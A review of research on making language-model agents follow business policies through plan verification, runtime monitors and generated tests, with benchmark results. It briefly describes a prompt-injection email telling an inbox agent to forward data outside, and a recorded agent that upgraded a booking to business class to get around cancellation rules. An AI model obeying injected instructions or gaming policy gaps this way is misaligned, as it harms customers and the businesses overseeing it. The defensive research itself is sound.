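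Fixing the plan before the first tool call prevents instructions hidden in the data an agent reads from adding calls to the plan. Meijer describes an agent that summarizes a user's inbox, where one email contains an instruction to forward the summary to an outsider. An agent that chooses its calls one at a time may obey. If the agent fixed its plan before reading the inbox, the email cannot add a call to it. A malicious user or a misleading tool description could still put such a call into the plan, so Meijer adds a rule that the contents of emails must not flow to outside addresses, and has a program check that the plan follows the rule.

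Another difference is who carries out the steps. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation*, note that classical process management assumes the steps are done either by people, whose judgement the company trusts, or by scripts, whose output is easy to check. A language model can return output in the right format with the wrong content. In a drug factory, for example, a model might classify a production fault as minor, major or critical, and a critical fault requires a report to the authorities. Software can restrict the answer to these three words and require a report whenever the answer is "critical", but it cannot tell whether "minor" was the right answer.

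Rombach and colleagues propose that the process model should determine which actions are available at each step, while the language model only carries them out. This would prevent skipped approvals and steps in the wrong order. Their paper is a research agenda and does not test a system.

### How Soteria checks a plan

Soteria, by He and colleagues, is the most complete system of this kind. Dantas and colleagues, who ended their survey's main search in May 2026, found no system that gave formally grounded guarantees for an agent's whole task.

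Soteria needs tool contracts and formal rules for each domain. A language model drafts them from the policy and the tool descriptions, and people then correct the drafts and add missing rules. This took a few hours for each of the three test domains and produced 24, 33 and 41 rules. The rules are first-order formulas over the tool calls in a trace.

For each request, the agent writes its plan in a small programming language that resembles Python. The plan is a guarded transition system, a graph whose states are stages of the procedure and whose transitions lead from one stage to the next. Each transition makes at most one tool call and has a guard that determines when the agent may take it. The plan ends in an accepting state if the agent has completed the request and in a halting state if the agent cannot safely continue.

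The verifier works through this graph and computes a symbolic state for each stage, a formula that describes every combination of values the agent might have at that point:

1. At the start, the formula contains what the agent knows about the request.
2. After a tool call, the verifier adds the tool's postcondition.
3. After a guard, it adds the guard's condition.
4. Where several branches meet, it joins their formulas with "or".

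Suppose the refund plan requires a manager's approval for amounts above $500 and stops if the manager refuses. Where the remaining branches meet, the symbolic state is "the amount is at most $500, or it is above $500 and a manager has approved". Soteria therefore preserves the connection between amount and approval, which the fast approximate checks for business processes lose.

The verifier then makes three checks:

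- **Contracts:** at every tool call, the symbolic state must imply the tool's precondition.
- **Progress:** some combination of values must lead to every stage, and the guards at each stage must cover all possible values. Otherwise the plan contains a useless branch or can get stuck.
- **Policy:** every rule must hold at every end state.

The policy check depends on what happened earlier, so the verifier keeps records that exist only for the proof. One is a numbered log of calls with their arguments and results, which lets a rule require one call to precede another. Another tracks which tool results each value came from, so a rule can require the agent to compute a refund from the booking record rather than invent an amount.

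Dafny, an automatic program verifier, tries to prove all these conditions. In the experiments, each stage had a time limit of ten seconds. Soteria rejects plans with loops, so every plan it accepts has a finite number of paths, although the values along those paths can vary without limit.

A plan can also rely on a language model's judgement, such as choosing suitable flights. In that case, the plan includes a condition the answer must meet, for instance that every chosen flight has enough seats. The verifier assumes the condition holds, and the application checks it when the model answers. This works for conditions that software can test, but not for judgements such as how severe a production fault is.

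### The cancellation plan and the missing check

The faulty airline plan looks up the booking, calculates its age and cancels if that is 24 hours or less, but it omits the required check for flights already flown. In words, the formal rule is:

For every cancellation, there is an earlier flown-flight check on the same reservation that returned "true" (no flights flown).

The plan passes the progress check. After the look-up and the calculation, the number of hours can be any value the tools' contracts allow. The two guards, "24 or less" and "more than 24", cover all of these values, and both branches are possible.

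The policy check examines both end states. On the branch that declines the request, the log contains no cancellation, so the rule holds. On the other branch, the log contains one cancellation but not the flown-flight check that the rule requires before it, so Dafny reports an error. Soteria then rejects the plan and reports the failed rule to the agent before the agent looks up the booking.

To repair the plan, the agent needs to add both a call to the flown-flight tool and a guard that stops the plan unless the call returns "true". Without the guard, the plan would still go on to cancel after a "false" result. The corrected plan has three traces: the agent stops because the customer has already flown, stops because the booking is too old, or cancels.

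### Repairs and sub-plans

When a check fails, the agent receives the error and writes another version, up to a fixed number of retries (eight in the main experiment). If no version passes every check, Soteria continues with the one that came closest and warns the agent about the rules that remain unproved. A runtime monitor then has to prevent any violation. An organization that wanted proof before execution would have to stop and hand the request to an employee.

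Soteria makes planning easier with sub-plans, which are previously verified procedures for standard tasks such as cancelling a booking. Each sub-plan has a contract that states what it requires and what it guarantees. The main plan can call a sub-plan like a tool, and the verifier relies on the sub-plan's contract instead of checking its steps again.

He and colleagues tested the effect of sub-plans with GPT-5.4-mini on airline tasks. With sub-plans, 48.5% of plans passed every check on the first attempt, and 65 of 68 eventually passed. Without them, 23.3% passed on the first attempt, and 38 of 60 eventually passed. Sub-plans also reduced the median plan from 11 stages to 8. Most failures with sub-plans were errors in the planning language, which a retry can fix, whereas without them the agent often kept breaking the same rule because the whole plan needed a new design.

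This suggests that the retailer could write and verify one sub-plan for refunds that includes the approval step. The agent would then only have to decide when to use it.

### Results on 207 tasks

In the main experiment, He and colleagues tested Soteria on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, and on 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long computer tasks such as editing documents and managing files. They compared it with an agent that had the policy only in its prompt and with three safeguards that check each call at run time: NeMo Guardrails, AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts. A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking any formal rule. The table gives Soteria's success rate, then the best alternative's.

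| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60.0% vs 50.0% | 35.1% vs 20.2% | 11.6% vs 2.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.0% vs 36.0% | 45.6% vs 38.6% | 16.3% vs 2.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0% vs 30.0% | 56.1% vs 31.6% | 9.3% vs 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% vs 56.0% | 90.4% vs 46.5% | 18.6% vs 11.6% |

Soteria did best in all twelve comparisons, but most of these figures come from a single run. In a separate test, the researchers ran the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini and allowed three planning retries. Soteria's average success rate was 50.8%, compared with 48.0% for AgentSpec, and the confidence intervals overlapped. With that model and fewer retries, the advantage over a good monitor may be small.

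The paper concludes that safety need not reduce usefulness. This holds for the airline and retail tasks but less clearly for Toolathlon. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of the Toolathlon tasks without a safeguard, counting runs that violated policy, and 18.6% with Soteria. Claude Haiku 4.5's completion rate fell from 16.3% to 9.3%.

Planning also raised costs on the airline and retail tasks, where Soteria wrote a new plan each time the customer replied. A task cost between 1.7 and 6.7 times as much as with the unguarded agent. With Claude Opus 4.6, an airline task cost about 80 cents instead of 32. On Toolathlon, where one plan was enough for each task, Soteria was cheaper than the unguarded agent with all four models because the agents wasted fewer steps. On the airline tasks, the median planning time was less than three seconds per turn and the 99th percentile was less than eight, which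 is acceptable for most customer service.

### How much the verification contributed

The researchers added Soteria's parts one at a time on the 50 airline tasks to separate their effects. The first row of the table comes from the main experiment.

| Set-up | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt, no plan | 29 | 34% | 25 | 28% |
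| Unverified plan | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| Verification added | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| Sub-plans added | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
| Runtime monitor added | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

Verification alone made little difference. It reduced violations from 13 to 10 with one model and from 27 to 24 with the other, and changes that small could be due to chance in a single run. For GPT-5.4-mini, writing a plan helped much more than verifying it. Only the monitor brought violations to zero.

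The proofs were probably correct, but the agent evidently often departed from the plans they covered. With sub-plans, nearly all of GPT-5.4-mini's plans passed verification, yet 12 violations remained without the monitor, and the three unverified plans could hardly account for all of them. In these experiments, the agent saw its plan as a flowchart of remaining steps but could call any tool. Because a proof applies only to the plan it verifies, a model that followed its plans more closely would get more protection from the same proofs.

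The experiment also had no set-up that combined the monitor with an unverified plan, so it is unclear how much verification adds once a monitor is in place. Verification could help a lot, because an agent that follows a verified plan is never blocked halfway through a task. But much of Soteria's success may come simply from having a plan. On retail tasks that required a change to the database, Claude Opus 4.6 made the expected type of change only 57% of the time without safeguards, and it often collected all the information it needed and then transferred the customer to a person. With Soteria it always made the change, because the plan specified which action to take, as an unverified plan might also have done.

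### What 100% conformance means

Soteria had no violations with any model on any benchmark, while the best alternative broke no rules in 93% of tasks. He and colleagues counted violations of the same formulas that the monitor enforced. A monitor that blocks every call that would break a formula will necessarily score 100% on rules about what an agent may do, so the result shows that the software works as designed but doesn't establish perfect compliance with the policies themselves.

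The score is more informative for duties that come later, because a monitor cannot force an agent to act. For example, one Toolathlon rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. Soteria checks that the plan includes this step before the plan runs, and checks again at the end of the task. The retailer's R4 imposes the same kind of duty by requiring a report after an unapproved refund.

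The researchers also changed the formulas while auditing the results, correcting some rules they had encoded wrongly and adding others that were missing. These corrections were sensible, but they show that the first set of rules still contained errors after people had reviewed it. The study does not report how many errors a fresh set would contain.

Some of the published formulas are still looser than the policy. The airline pays $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one, but the compensation formula accepts either amount regardless of what happened, so an agent could pay $100 per passenger for a delay. Another formula allows the agent to cancel any insured booking, although an example plan in the same paper also checks that the customer's reason is health or weather.

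One recorded run shows how an agent might exploit such a gap. An unguarded agent upgraded a booking to business class and then cancelled it, because business-class bookings can be cancelled. The paper calls this a workaround that the policy does not permit, but none of the 24 airline formulas seems to forbid it. An agent that upgraded the booking, looked it up again and checked for flown flights would satisfy the cancellation rules.

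The formulas also omit rules that can't be checked from tool calls alone, such as the requirement that the customer agree to a change. When Yu, Kim and Choi tested an agent on the same airline benchmark, the clause on customer confirmation had a large effect on the violation rate. Soteria's airline rules contain no such clause, so its agents could have skipped confirmation every time and still scored 100%. An independent test would compare the monitor's verdicts with those of people who check a sample of runs against the written policy.

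### Plans in plain language

Soteria's agent writes its plans in a formal language. Other systems let the model plan in ordinary prose and then translate the plan into a formal language. If the translation is wrong, the checker's proof applies to a different plan from the one the agent will carry out.

*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for everyday planning, such as scheduling a week or cooking several dishes at once. GPT-4 writes the plan, extracts rules from the user's request and translates both for PRISM, a model checker. The user sees each rule in plain language and confirms or rejects it. If the plan breaks a rule, GPT-4 tries again, for up to three attempts in total.

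A user who reads only the English version of a rule can miss an error in its logical formula. For the rule that nobody may brown the meatballs before mixing the ingredients, VeriPlan's template is G(¬brown U mix). The G applies the rule at every step, so once the mixing is over, the formula forbids browning until somebody mixes again. It therefore rejects the correct order unless "mix" stays true after the mixing ends.

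Users can also set how strict each rule is. The checker then tests a random sample of the rules and is less likely to include those with a low setting. This is convenient for a preference such as morning meetings, but an organization needs the checker to test R3 every time.

Twelve people tried VeriPlan in a study that removed its features one at a time. They rated its output and usefulness significantly higher than those of the language model alone. When they could not review the rules, five gave up after at most two attempts because the system had misunderstood their requests and they could not correct it. The study measured people's impressions and did not count how many accepted plans were correct. VeriPlan's plans have no branches, and nothing checks whether anyone follows them, so it addresses a simpler problem than Soteria.

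In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) had language models translate prose plans into state diagrams and the expected behaviour into temporal logic, then ran a model checker. On a simplified version of the benchmark PlanBench, GPT-5 classified plans as valid or invalid with an F1 of 96.3%. Its translations were almost always free of syntax errors, but the researchers left the problem of fully preserving meaning to future work. This level of accuracy is useful for finding mistakes, but it does not prove that any particular plan is valid.

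### Checking the workflow once

Some developers write a fixed workflow in a framework such as LangGraph or CrewAI, so the language model only fills in the steps and never makes a new plan. This is much closer to a business process, because the developer can check the workflow once before anyone uses it.

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that reads the workflow graph directly from the program code of four such frameworks and looks for structural faults, such as a step with no way out. In one example, a developer adds a step that drafts replies to ordinary emails but forgets to connect it to the step that sends them. A test that used only urgent emails would miss the fault, because those still work. The tool reports the exact path on which the agent gets stuck.

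The tool also checks rules about the order of steps by following every path through the graph. In one workflow, it found a path that skipped a required human review, which the researchers' random test runs had missed. Its structural checks took about a tenth of a second on a graph with 5,000 steps.

The researchers wrote the 18 test workflows themselves and put faults in some of them on purpose. Five had structural faults and ten had no human approval step, but these figures do not measure how common such faults are in practice.

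Agentproof ignores the conditions on branches and treats every path as possible. It can require a human step before every call to a given tool, but it cannot limit this requirement to refunds above $500. A workflow that correctly sends only those larger refunds to a manager would therefore fail. The default version of the check is too lenient, because it passes any workflow that contains a human step, even on an unrelated branch. The paper reports one false alarm from this default check, on a low-risk workflow that arguably needed no human step. It does not measure how many false alarms come from treating every path as possible.

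Its rules need to be written as carefully as any others. One example policy is meant to ensure that software deployments are approved, but it requires the approval to come after the deployment. If R3 were written the same way, it would let the agent pay before asking the manager.

The retailer could combine the two methods, using a tool like Agentproof to find broken paths whenever a developer changes the workflow and a verifier like Soteria's to check conditions that involve amounts and results.

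### No process compliance checker for language-model plans yet

No published study appears to have run Regorous, or any other checker based on defeasible deontic logic, on a plan written by a language model. Researchers have, however, used language models to write rules in this logic.

In the nearest example, from Waldner and colleagues, the planner for a simulated robot arm discards moves that it predicts will break the law. The planner is not a language model, and its actions are pushes on a cube. Waldner and colleagues also cite earlier work using the logic to supervise software agents that learn by trial and error, and to check the manoeuvres of simulated automated vehicles.

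There is no obvious technical barrier to checking a whole plan in advance. A plan without loops would give Regorous a finite number of paths to check, and the tool contracts describe the effects of each step. The main difficulty is that tool results are unknown before the plan runs, but the checker only needs to distinguish results that matter to a rule. In the refund plan, the look-up can return 16 combinations of four yes-or-no properties: late, recalled, flagged and large. The manager's answer divides each of the eight large cases in two, which makes 24 cases.

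Speed should not be a problem either. In the robot experiment, each legal decision took 16.6 milliseconds with a set of 12 rules. If each of the 24 cases has four steps, the refund plan needs 96 decisions, which would take about 1.6 seconds at that rate.

Unlike Soteria's hard constraints, such a checker could report unresolved conflicts, such as the one between R2 and R5, and accept a compensated violation where the organization allows one. Until someone builds and tests this combination, the evidence on process compliance checkers remains separate from the evidence on agents' plans.

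### When a verified plan guarantees compliance

A verified plan guarantees compliance with the written policy if four conditions hold:

1. The formal rules have the same meaning as the policy.
2. The tools behave as their contracts state.
3. The facts that the tools return are correct and remain so until the agent acts on them.
4. The agent follows the plan, or other software blocks every call that would break a rule.

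The loose airline formulas show how the first condition can fail even after several people have worked on the rules.

Soteria partly tests the second condition while the agent works. After each call, it compares the result with the tool's postcondition and stops if they don't match, because the proof may then be invalid. Stopping limits further damage but cannot undo the call. The check also misses any effect not listed in the contract, such as the cancelled warranty.

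Even with correct rules and a correct proof, an agent can act wrongly if its facts are wrong. In the robot experiment, the law-abiding version of the planner came under the duty to leave the forbidden cell 129 times. In 68 of those cases, the cube was not in the cell, so the robot was correcting a violation that had never happened. Waldner and colleagues reduced such errors by treating the cube as larger than it was, which raised compliance from 64.7% to 88.7%. If the retailer's delivery dates may be wrong by a day, it could add a similar margin by having the agent refer any return close to the 30-day limit to an employee.

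Facts can also change after the agent has read them. If a manager takes two days to approve a refund, the fraud team may flag the account in the meantime. The plan should have the agent read the flag again immediately before the refund. That still leaves a short gap between the check and the payment, which the retailer can close only by having the refund tool check the flag as part of the payment.

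Similar problems arise when an agent writes several plans for one customer. Two plans that each refund $400 on the same order may both pass, although together they exceed the $500 limit. The verifier can prevent this only if it has a record of earlier refunds when it checks each new plan.

An organization can meet the fourth condition in two ways. One is Soteria's strict mode, in which the application accepts only verified plans and permits only the calls the plan allows at each stage. The proof then covers everything the agent does. But strict mode also blocks harmless calls. If a customer cancelling one booking asks about another, the agent cannot look it up until it has a new plan.

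In the guided mode that He and colleagues tested, the agent may leave the plan. The proof still shows that a compliant way to finish the task exists, and the agent can return to it after a blocked call. But the proof no longer covers the calls the agent actually makes, so compliance depends on the monitor.

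## Checking each tool call just before it runs

When He and colleagues tested Soteria's parts separately, only the runtime monitor reduced violations to zero. A monitor needs no plan, so developers can also use it with agents that choose each call only after reading the last result.

### R3 as a precondition

R3, which requires a manager's approval for refunds above $500, becomes a condition on the refund tool:

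refund_allowed → (amount ≤ 500 ∨ approved)

Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, built a monitor that uses such conditions. An expert writes the rules in advance and lists the facts the monitor needs for each tool, here "amount" and "approved". When the agent proposes a refund, the check has four steps:

1. A language model fills in the facts from the call's arguments and the conversation so far.
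2. The monitor gives a solver the rule, the facts and the statement "refund_allowed".
3. The solver determines whether all of these can be true together.
4. If they can, the refund goes ahead. Otherwise the monitor blocks it and shows the agent a minimal set of statements that contradict one another. The agent may revise its call up to three times.

For the unapproved $800 refund, the facts are amount = 800 and approved = false. Neither side of the "or" is true, so "refund_allowed" contradicts the rule and the monitor blocks the call.

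The direction of the arrow matters because the formula "approved → refund_allowed" does not restrict refunds without approval. The solver could still make "refund_allowed" true when "approved" is false. Amazon's automated reasoning tool made this mistake with the airline's cancellation rule. Its formula allowed cancellations within 24 hours of booking but did not forbid later ones. Winston and colleagues had to tighten such rules through extra prompting and manual review.

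A missing fact can also let a violation through. If the language model leaves "approved" blank, the solver can set it to true, and the $800 refund passes. The retailer should instead have the solver check whether the call could break the rule, given the known facts. The monitor would then block an $800 refund when approval is unknown, but not a $400 refund, which doesn't need approval.

Winston and colleagues tested their monitor on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench, with GPT-4.1 as the agent and four attempts at each task. The monitor reduced the share of the agent's database changes that were invalid from about half to 29%. With the monitor, the agent also made fewer correct changes, and its success rate rose only slightly.

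Wrong facts may explain part of the 29% error rate, because GPT-4o supplied the facts in this experiment and a wrong one can lead the solver to a wrong decision. Some invalid calls, such as a change to the wrong flight, may also have broken no encoded rule. The published results do not separate these causes. Winston and colleagues also repaired some gaps in their rules that they had found by running the benchmark, so the monitor might do worse on new tasks.

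### Guard code and read-only gates

R3 hardly needs a solver, because once the amount and the approval are known, a line of ordinary code gives the same answer. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025), a study from IBM Research, uses language models to write this kind of code. One step assigns passages of the policy to tools and creates example requests that comply with or violate each rule. The next step turns these examples into tests and rewrites the code until it passes them or the attempts run out. The finished code can read the tool call's arguments, the chat history and the results of look-up tools.

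The guards contained many errors. The best ones passed 82% of 61 hand-written tests when people assigned rules to tools, and 75% when a language model did. They still helped on the 22 τ-bench airline tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. The success rate on a single attempt rose from 45% to 68.5%, and the share of tasks in which the agent succeeded on all ten attempts rose from 22.7% to 50%.

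Those tasks barely penalize a guard that blocks too much, because the right response is usually to refuse. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested IBM's guards on all 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench and measured the share of tasks that the agent completed in all four attempts. (The system it presents is unrelated to the contract checker PolicyGuard.) IBM's guards raised this share from 46% to 52% for GPT 5.4 but lowered it from 72% to 58% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 48% to 44% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude's share fell most on tasks that required a change to the database, from 50% to 19%. Kang and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own system, but the result is plausible given how many hand-written tests the guards failed.

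Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, wrote four checks by hand. Each one, which they call a gate, reads the proposed call and the current database and either allows the call or rejects it with a reason. The gates enforce these rules on the airline tasks:

- The agent may cancel a booking only if its fare, age, insurance and flown flights make it eligible.
- A baggage change must respect the free allowance and may not remove bags.
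- The number of passengers on a booking may not change.
- The agent must read a record before changing it.

With GPT-4o mini as the agent, the gates raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. A second experiment with three times as many runs gave almost the same improvement. With GPT-5.2, the success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but nobody has repeated that test and its margin of error is wide.

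Reddy and colleagues then compared each blocked call with the benchmark's correct solution. The cancellation gate was right to block all 161 of the calls it stopped, but 40 of the 42 calls blocked by the baggage gate were legitimate. An average over all four gates would have hidden this failure, so an organization should audit each rule separately. Reddy and colleagues also tested gates on eight retail tasks, where the tools already enforce many of the rules, and found no benefit. If the retailer controls the refund tool's code, the best place for R3 is inside the tool, where no agent can skip it.

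A gate also needs a rule for what happens when it fails. Reddy and colleagues let a call proceed if a gate crashes, so that a programming error doesn't block legitimate calls. For refunds, blocking the call is safer, because the retailer can still pay a delayed refund the next day.

### Rules about earlier events

The amount of a refund is in the call, but the approval is an earlier event. Palumbo and colleagues keep a graph of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results, with an arrow from each event to the later ones it may have influenced. Their Datalog rules can then refer to the history behind a call as well as its arguments. With approvals recorded for each order, R3 becomes:

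`Deny(a) :- Refund(a), Amount(a, m), m > 500, Order(a, x), not Approved(x).`

The graph also allows rules about how information flows. For example, the retailer could forbid the agent from emailing one customer if it read another customer's record while preparing the email. This rule would sometimes block a harmless email, because the graph records what may have influenced the text, not what the text contains.

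In a test with five cooperating agents that query a US drug database, the policy required each agent to have a supervisor's approval in its current session. Without the monitor, the agents made 40 unauthorized queries in 15 runs. With it, they made none and still reached the correct answer in every run. Each run took about 67 seconds instead of 59, mainly because agents had to obtain approval and try again after being blocked.

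Palumbo and colleagues also ran all 50 airline and 114 retail tasks of τ²-bench with three leading models. With the monitor, the average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks, although Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse on the airline tasks. The median decision took less than a millisecond, even with 32 agents running at once.

An earlier version of the system, from February 2026, seemed far more effective. According to Yu and colleagues, it raised the success rate from 58% to 98%, but on only six selected tasks. The gates built by Reddy and colleagues also did better on selected tasks, gaining 30 percentage points on eight of them and 12 on the full set. A monitor helps most where agents break rules, so testing it on such tasks overstates its value in ordinary work.

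AgentSpec and Agent-C also enforce rules about order. In AgentSpec, a developer writes rules with a trigger, a condition and a response, such as blocking the action or recording it in a log. Dantas and colleagues report that AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents and all hazardous actions by simulated household robots, with a delay of milliseconds per rule. Yu and colleagues note that when a language model wrote AgentSpec rules for robots, the rules had a precision of 96% but a recall of only 71%.

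Agent-C, whose rules use words such as "Before" and "After", intervenes earlier, while the language model is still generating a tool call. It uses a solver to steer the model towards a call that complies. Dantas and colleagues report that this raised GPT-5's conformance from 83.7% to 100% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 77.4% to 100%. GPT-5 also completed more tasks, 70.6% instead of 66.1%, perhaps because it received a permitted alternative and not just a refusal.

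The table shows what kind of rule each approach can state.

| Approach | Rules it can state | Example for the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Solver preconditions | Conditions and arithmetic on the call and the known facts | No refund above $500 without approval |
| Guard code | Anything a short program can compute from the call, the chat history and look-ups | No replacement unless the item is in stock |
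| Read-only gates | Conditions on the call and the current database | No refund to an account with a fraud flag |
| Datalog over an event graph | The same conditions, plus rules about which events led to the call | No refund unless approval came in this session |
| AgentSpec | Conditions on the current state and earlier actions | No refund before the order look-up |
| Agent-C | The order of calls | Identify the customer before any refund |

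### What a monitor gains and loses without a plan

A monitor checks only the order's actual price, such as $800, while plan verification has to cover every price the order might have. The monitor also uses the latest data, such as a fraud flag set while the agent was waiting for a manager. Loops and parallel calls matter much less because the monitor follows only the execution that happens.

However, a monitor cannot make the agent send the report that R4 requires. Zwerdling and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation of their guards. The retailer's application could check for unmet duties when the agent finishes and send the report itself, but that requires software in addition to the monitor.

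A block can also come too late, as it did for the customer left with two flight bookings. Suppose the refund agent emails a customer that $800 is on its way and then calls the refund tool. The monitor stops the payment, but the customer has already been promised the money. The monitor judged each call correctly by itself, and the problem was their order. The retailer could add a rule against announcing a refund before paying it, but someone has to think of that rule in advance.

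### Blocked calls and unfinished tasks

Preventing a violation does not ensure that the agent completes the customer's request. On the airline tasks where at least one of their gates was triggered, Reddy and colleagues found that the agent succeeded in 33% of runs with the gates and 14% without them. On one task, the agent repeatedly triggered the same gate and never found a permitted solution.

In their survey, Dantas and colleagues highlight a more extreme result from a study on τ-bench. A monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe calls, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The study used two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, and nobody has reproduced its figures.

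The other experiments suggest that such a collapse is not inevitable. Success rates rose in the tests by Palumbo and colleagues, who used much stronger models. Yu and colleagues also improved the reliability of a small model, so model size is not the whole explanation. The studies also differ in their rules, tasks and feedback after a block. An organization should therefore measure completed tasks as well as blocked calls before it relies on a monitor.

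Dantas and colleagues rated the evidence for nine main claims with GRADE, a system from medicine that grades how close a reported figure probably is to the truth. Seven claims received the lowest rating, "very low", which means further studies would probably produce substantially different figures. These seven include every claim about enforcement, such as the claim that systems like Agent-C achieve 100% conformance. Most are based on one or two studies in narrow domains.

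Even these ratings are lenient. The survey started every claim at "high" and then subtracted points, while GRADE's guidelines start observational studies at "low". The survey is also incomplete. When the researchers repeated their search in September 2026, they found ten eligible studies they had missed. The low ratings mean that a company cannot assume it will see the published percentages with its own agent, but they do not mean that monitors fail.

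### Rules that depend on what the customer said

The airline's agent must offer travel insurance and get the customer's explicit confirmation before it books a flight. A booking call without insurance looks the same whether the customer declined the offer or never received one. Kang and colleagues therefore argue that monitors that check a call's arguments and structure miss much of a typical policy. They classify about two-thirds of the airline's requirements as procedural, a category that includes consent, summaries for the customer, required look-ups and the order of steps.

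That share overstates the problem, because a log of tool calls is enough to check look-ups and much of the order of calls. The same paper's comparison describes the solver-based monitor of Winston and colleagues as receiving only arguments, although the monitor uses a language model to process the conversation. The comparison also lists IBM's guards as having no access to the chat history, but Zwerdling and colleagues include that history among the guards' inputs. Consent and offers are still hard to check, because no database field records them unless someone creates one.

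PolicyGuard, by Kang and colleagues, leaves the whole decision to a second language model. Before each change to the database, this model reads the full conversation, the policy and a checklist for the tool. It marks each requirement as met or not met, and if it blocks the call, it sends the agent feedback on what is missing. With PolicyGuard, the share of airline tasks completed in all four attempts rose from 46% to 58% for GPT 5.4, from 72% to 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 48% to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For GPT 5.4, the whole gain came from tasks where the agent should refuse.

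In another test, the researchers hid the conversation from the second model. The agent then succeeded in none of 104 attempts at tasks that required a change, compared with 26% when the second model could read the conversation. This shows that the second model needs evidence of consent, but not that the evidence has to be a transcript, because a model told to insist on confirmation will block everything if it cannot see any.

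PolicyGuard also loses the main advantage of formal rules, because a language model makes the final decision. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt the system, conversations took 74% longer on average.

### Recording the conversation as facts

Yu and colleagues instead propose recording the relevant parts of a conversation as facts and applying fixed rules to them. Their monitor, NOMOS, accepts facts only from tool results and the customer's own messages, so an agent's claim that the customer has agreed does not count. A confirmation is valid for one attempted change, so the agent has to ask again if that attempt fails.

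With NOMOS, the share of database changes that violated the hand-encoded policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% on airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on retail tasks. NOMOS enforced rules compiled from the policy text, while the researchers counted violations with a separate, hand-written set, so these figures are more informative than those of a monitor graded on its own rules. But part of the airline improvement came from the agent attempting far fewer changes, 116 instead of 353.

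Compiling the rules automatically produced faults that a person would be unlikely to make. One draft rule barred the agent from using any tool until it had identified the customer, including the tools that identify customers. Simple checks on rules and tool descriptions found structural faults in 37% of the airline drafts and 13% of the retail drafts. Other faults appeared only when the researchers replayed old conversations. In a telecom test, a rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is when the company needs to send them. The rule would have blocked 47 of 49 requests in conversations that had ended successfully.

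Recording facts works well for tool results, which have fixed fields, but a customer's message must first be interpreted. Kang and colleagues point out that the published Datalog rules for the airline look for keywords in messages, which can fail when customers use other words. A search for "yes" would also accept "yes, but not to that card". A language model understands such sentences better, but it can make mistakes. If it records a confirmation the customer never gave, the solver will correctly apply the rule to a false fact and release the money.

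When money is involved, the retailer can avoid relying on a language model to interpret the customer's messages. Its chat window could show a button with the order number, the amount and the card, and a click would record exactly those details. The monitor would then compare the refund call with that record. Customers could also choose a reason for their return from a list. A language model still has to interpret anything customers can express only in their own words, and the retailer should have an employee confirm the interpretation before an expensive decision.

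Some facts should never come from the customer, however clearly the customer states them. In one airline task, a customer gives false information about a booking to get a cancellation. Reddy and colleagues' agents handled this correctly in all 16 attempts with the gates and in at most one of 16 without them, because the cancellation gate used the database instead of the customer's claims. For the same reason, R3's approval must come from the manager's own account, not from a customer who says a manager agreed.

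### Tests built from a manual

All these monitors need tests, and writing tests by hand is slow. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MANTRA*, generate them from a written manual and a list of tools. Their method works as follows:

1. A program selects related passages from the manual, and a language model invents a task that involves them.
2. The model writes checks for this task, such as "the agent must call the inventory tool before it assigns a warehouse worker" or "the agent must not create a purchase order".
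3. The model separately describes when the manual permits each tool and what the tool changes.
4. A solver looks for a sequence of calls that passes the checks but breaks this description. Such a sequence means that the checks are too loose or the description is too strict.
5. For each check, the solver also looks for a sequence that the description permits and only this check rejects. Such a check may be too strict.
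6. A language model repairs the faulty part and the solver searches again, for up to five rounds. Unresolved cases go to a person.

Suppose the checks for a refund task required a refund and an email but mistakenly omitted the manager's approval. If the separate description included R3, the solver would find the sequence "look up, refund $800, email", which passes the checks but violates the description. This would reveal the missing approval check before anyone used the test on an agent.

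The solver compares two readings of the manual with each other, not with the manual itself, so a faulty test passes if the model misreads a sentence the same way twice. Anand and colleagues inspected every test that the solver had accepted and found no such case, although they removed a few tests for other faults. Of 703 generated tasks, 285 in six domains reached the final benchmark. The discarded tasks may cover some of the manuals' most ambiguous passages, which are also the most likely to confuse an agent.

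When six models attempted the 285 tasks, 76% of the 10,895 failed checks involved a call that the agent never made. A monitor can catch some of these omissions, such as when the agent tries to assign a worker after skipping the inventory check. But if the agent stops early, the monitor has no call to block. Plan verification should help more with such failures, although nobody has tested it on this benchmark.

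MANTRA examines only tool calls, so an agent can pass every check and still promise a forbidden refund in conversation or misjudge what counts as a fair remedy. The solver checks only sequences of up to 16 calls, so it can miss a contradiction that appears only in a longer sequence. The tasks are invented, so an agent's failure rate on them does not predict how often it will break a rule with real customers.

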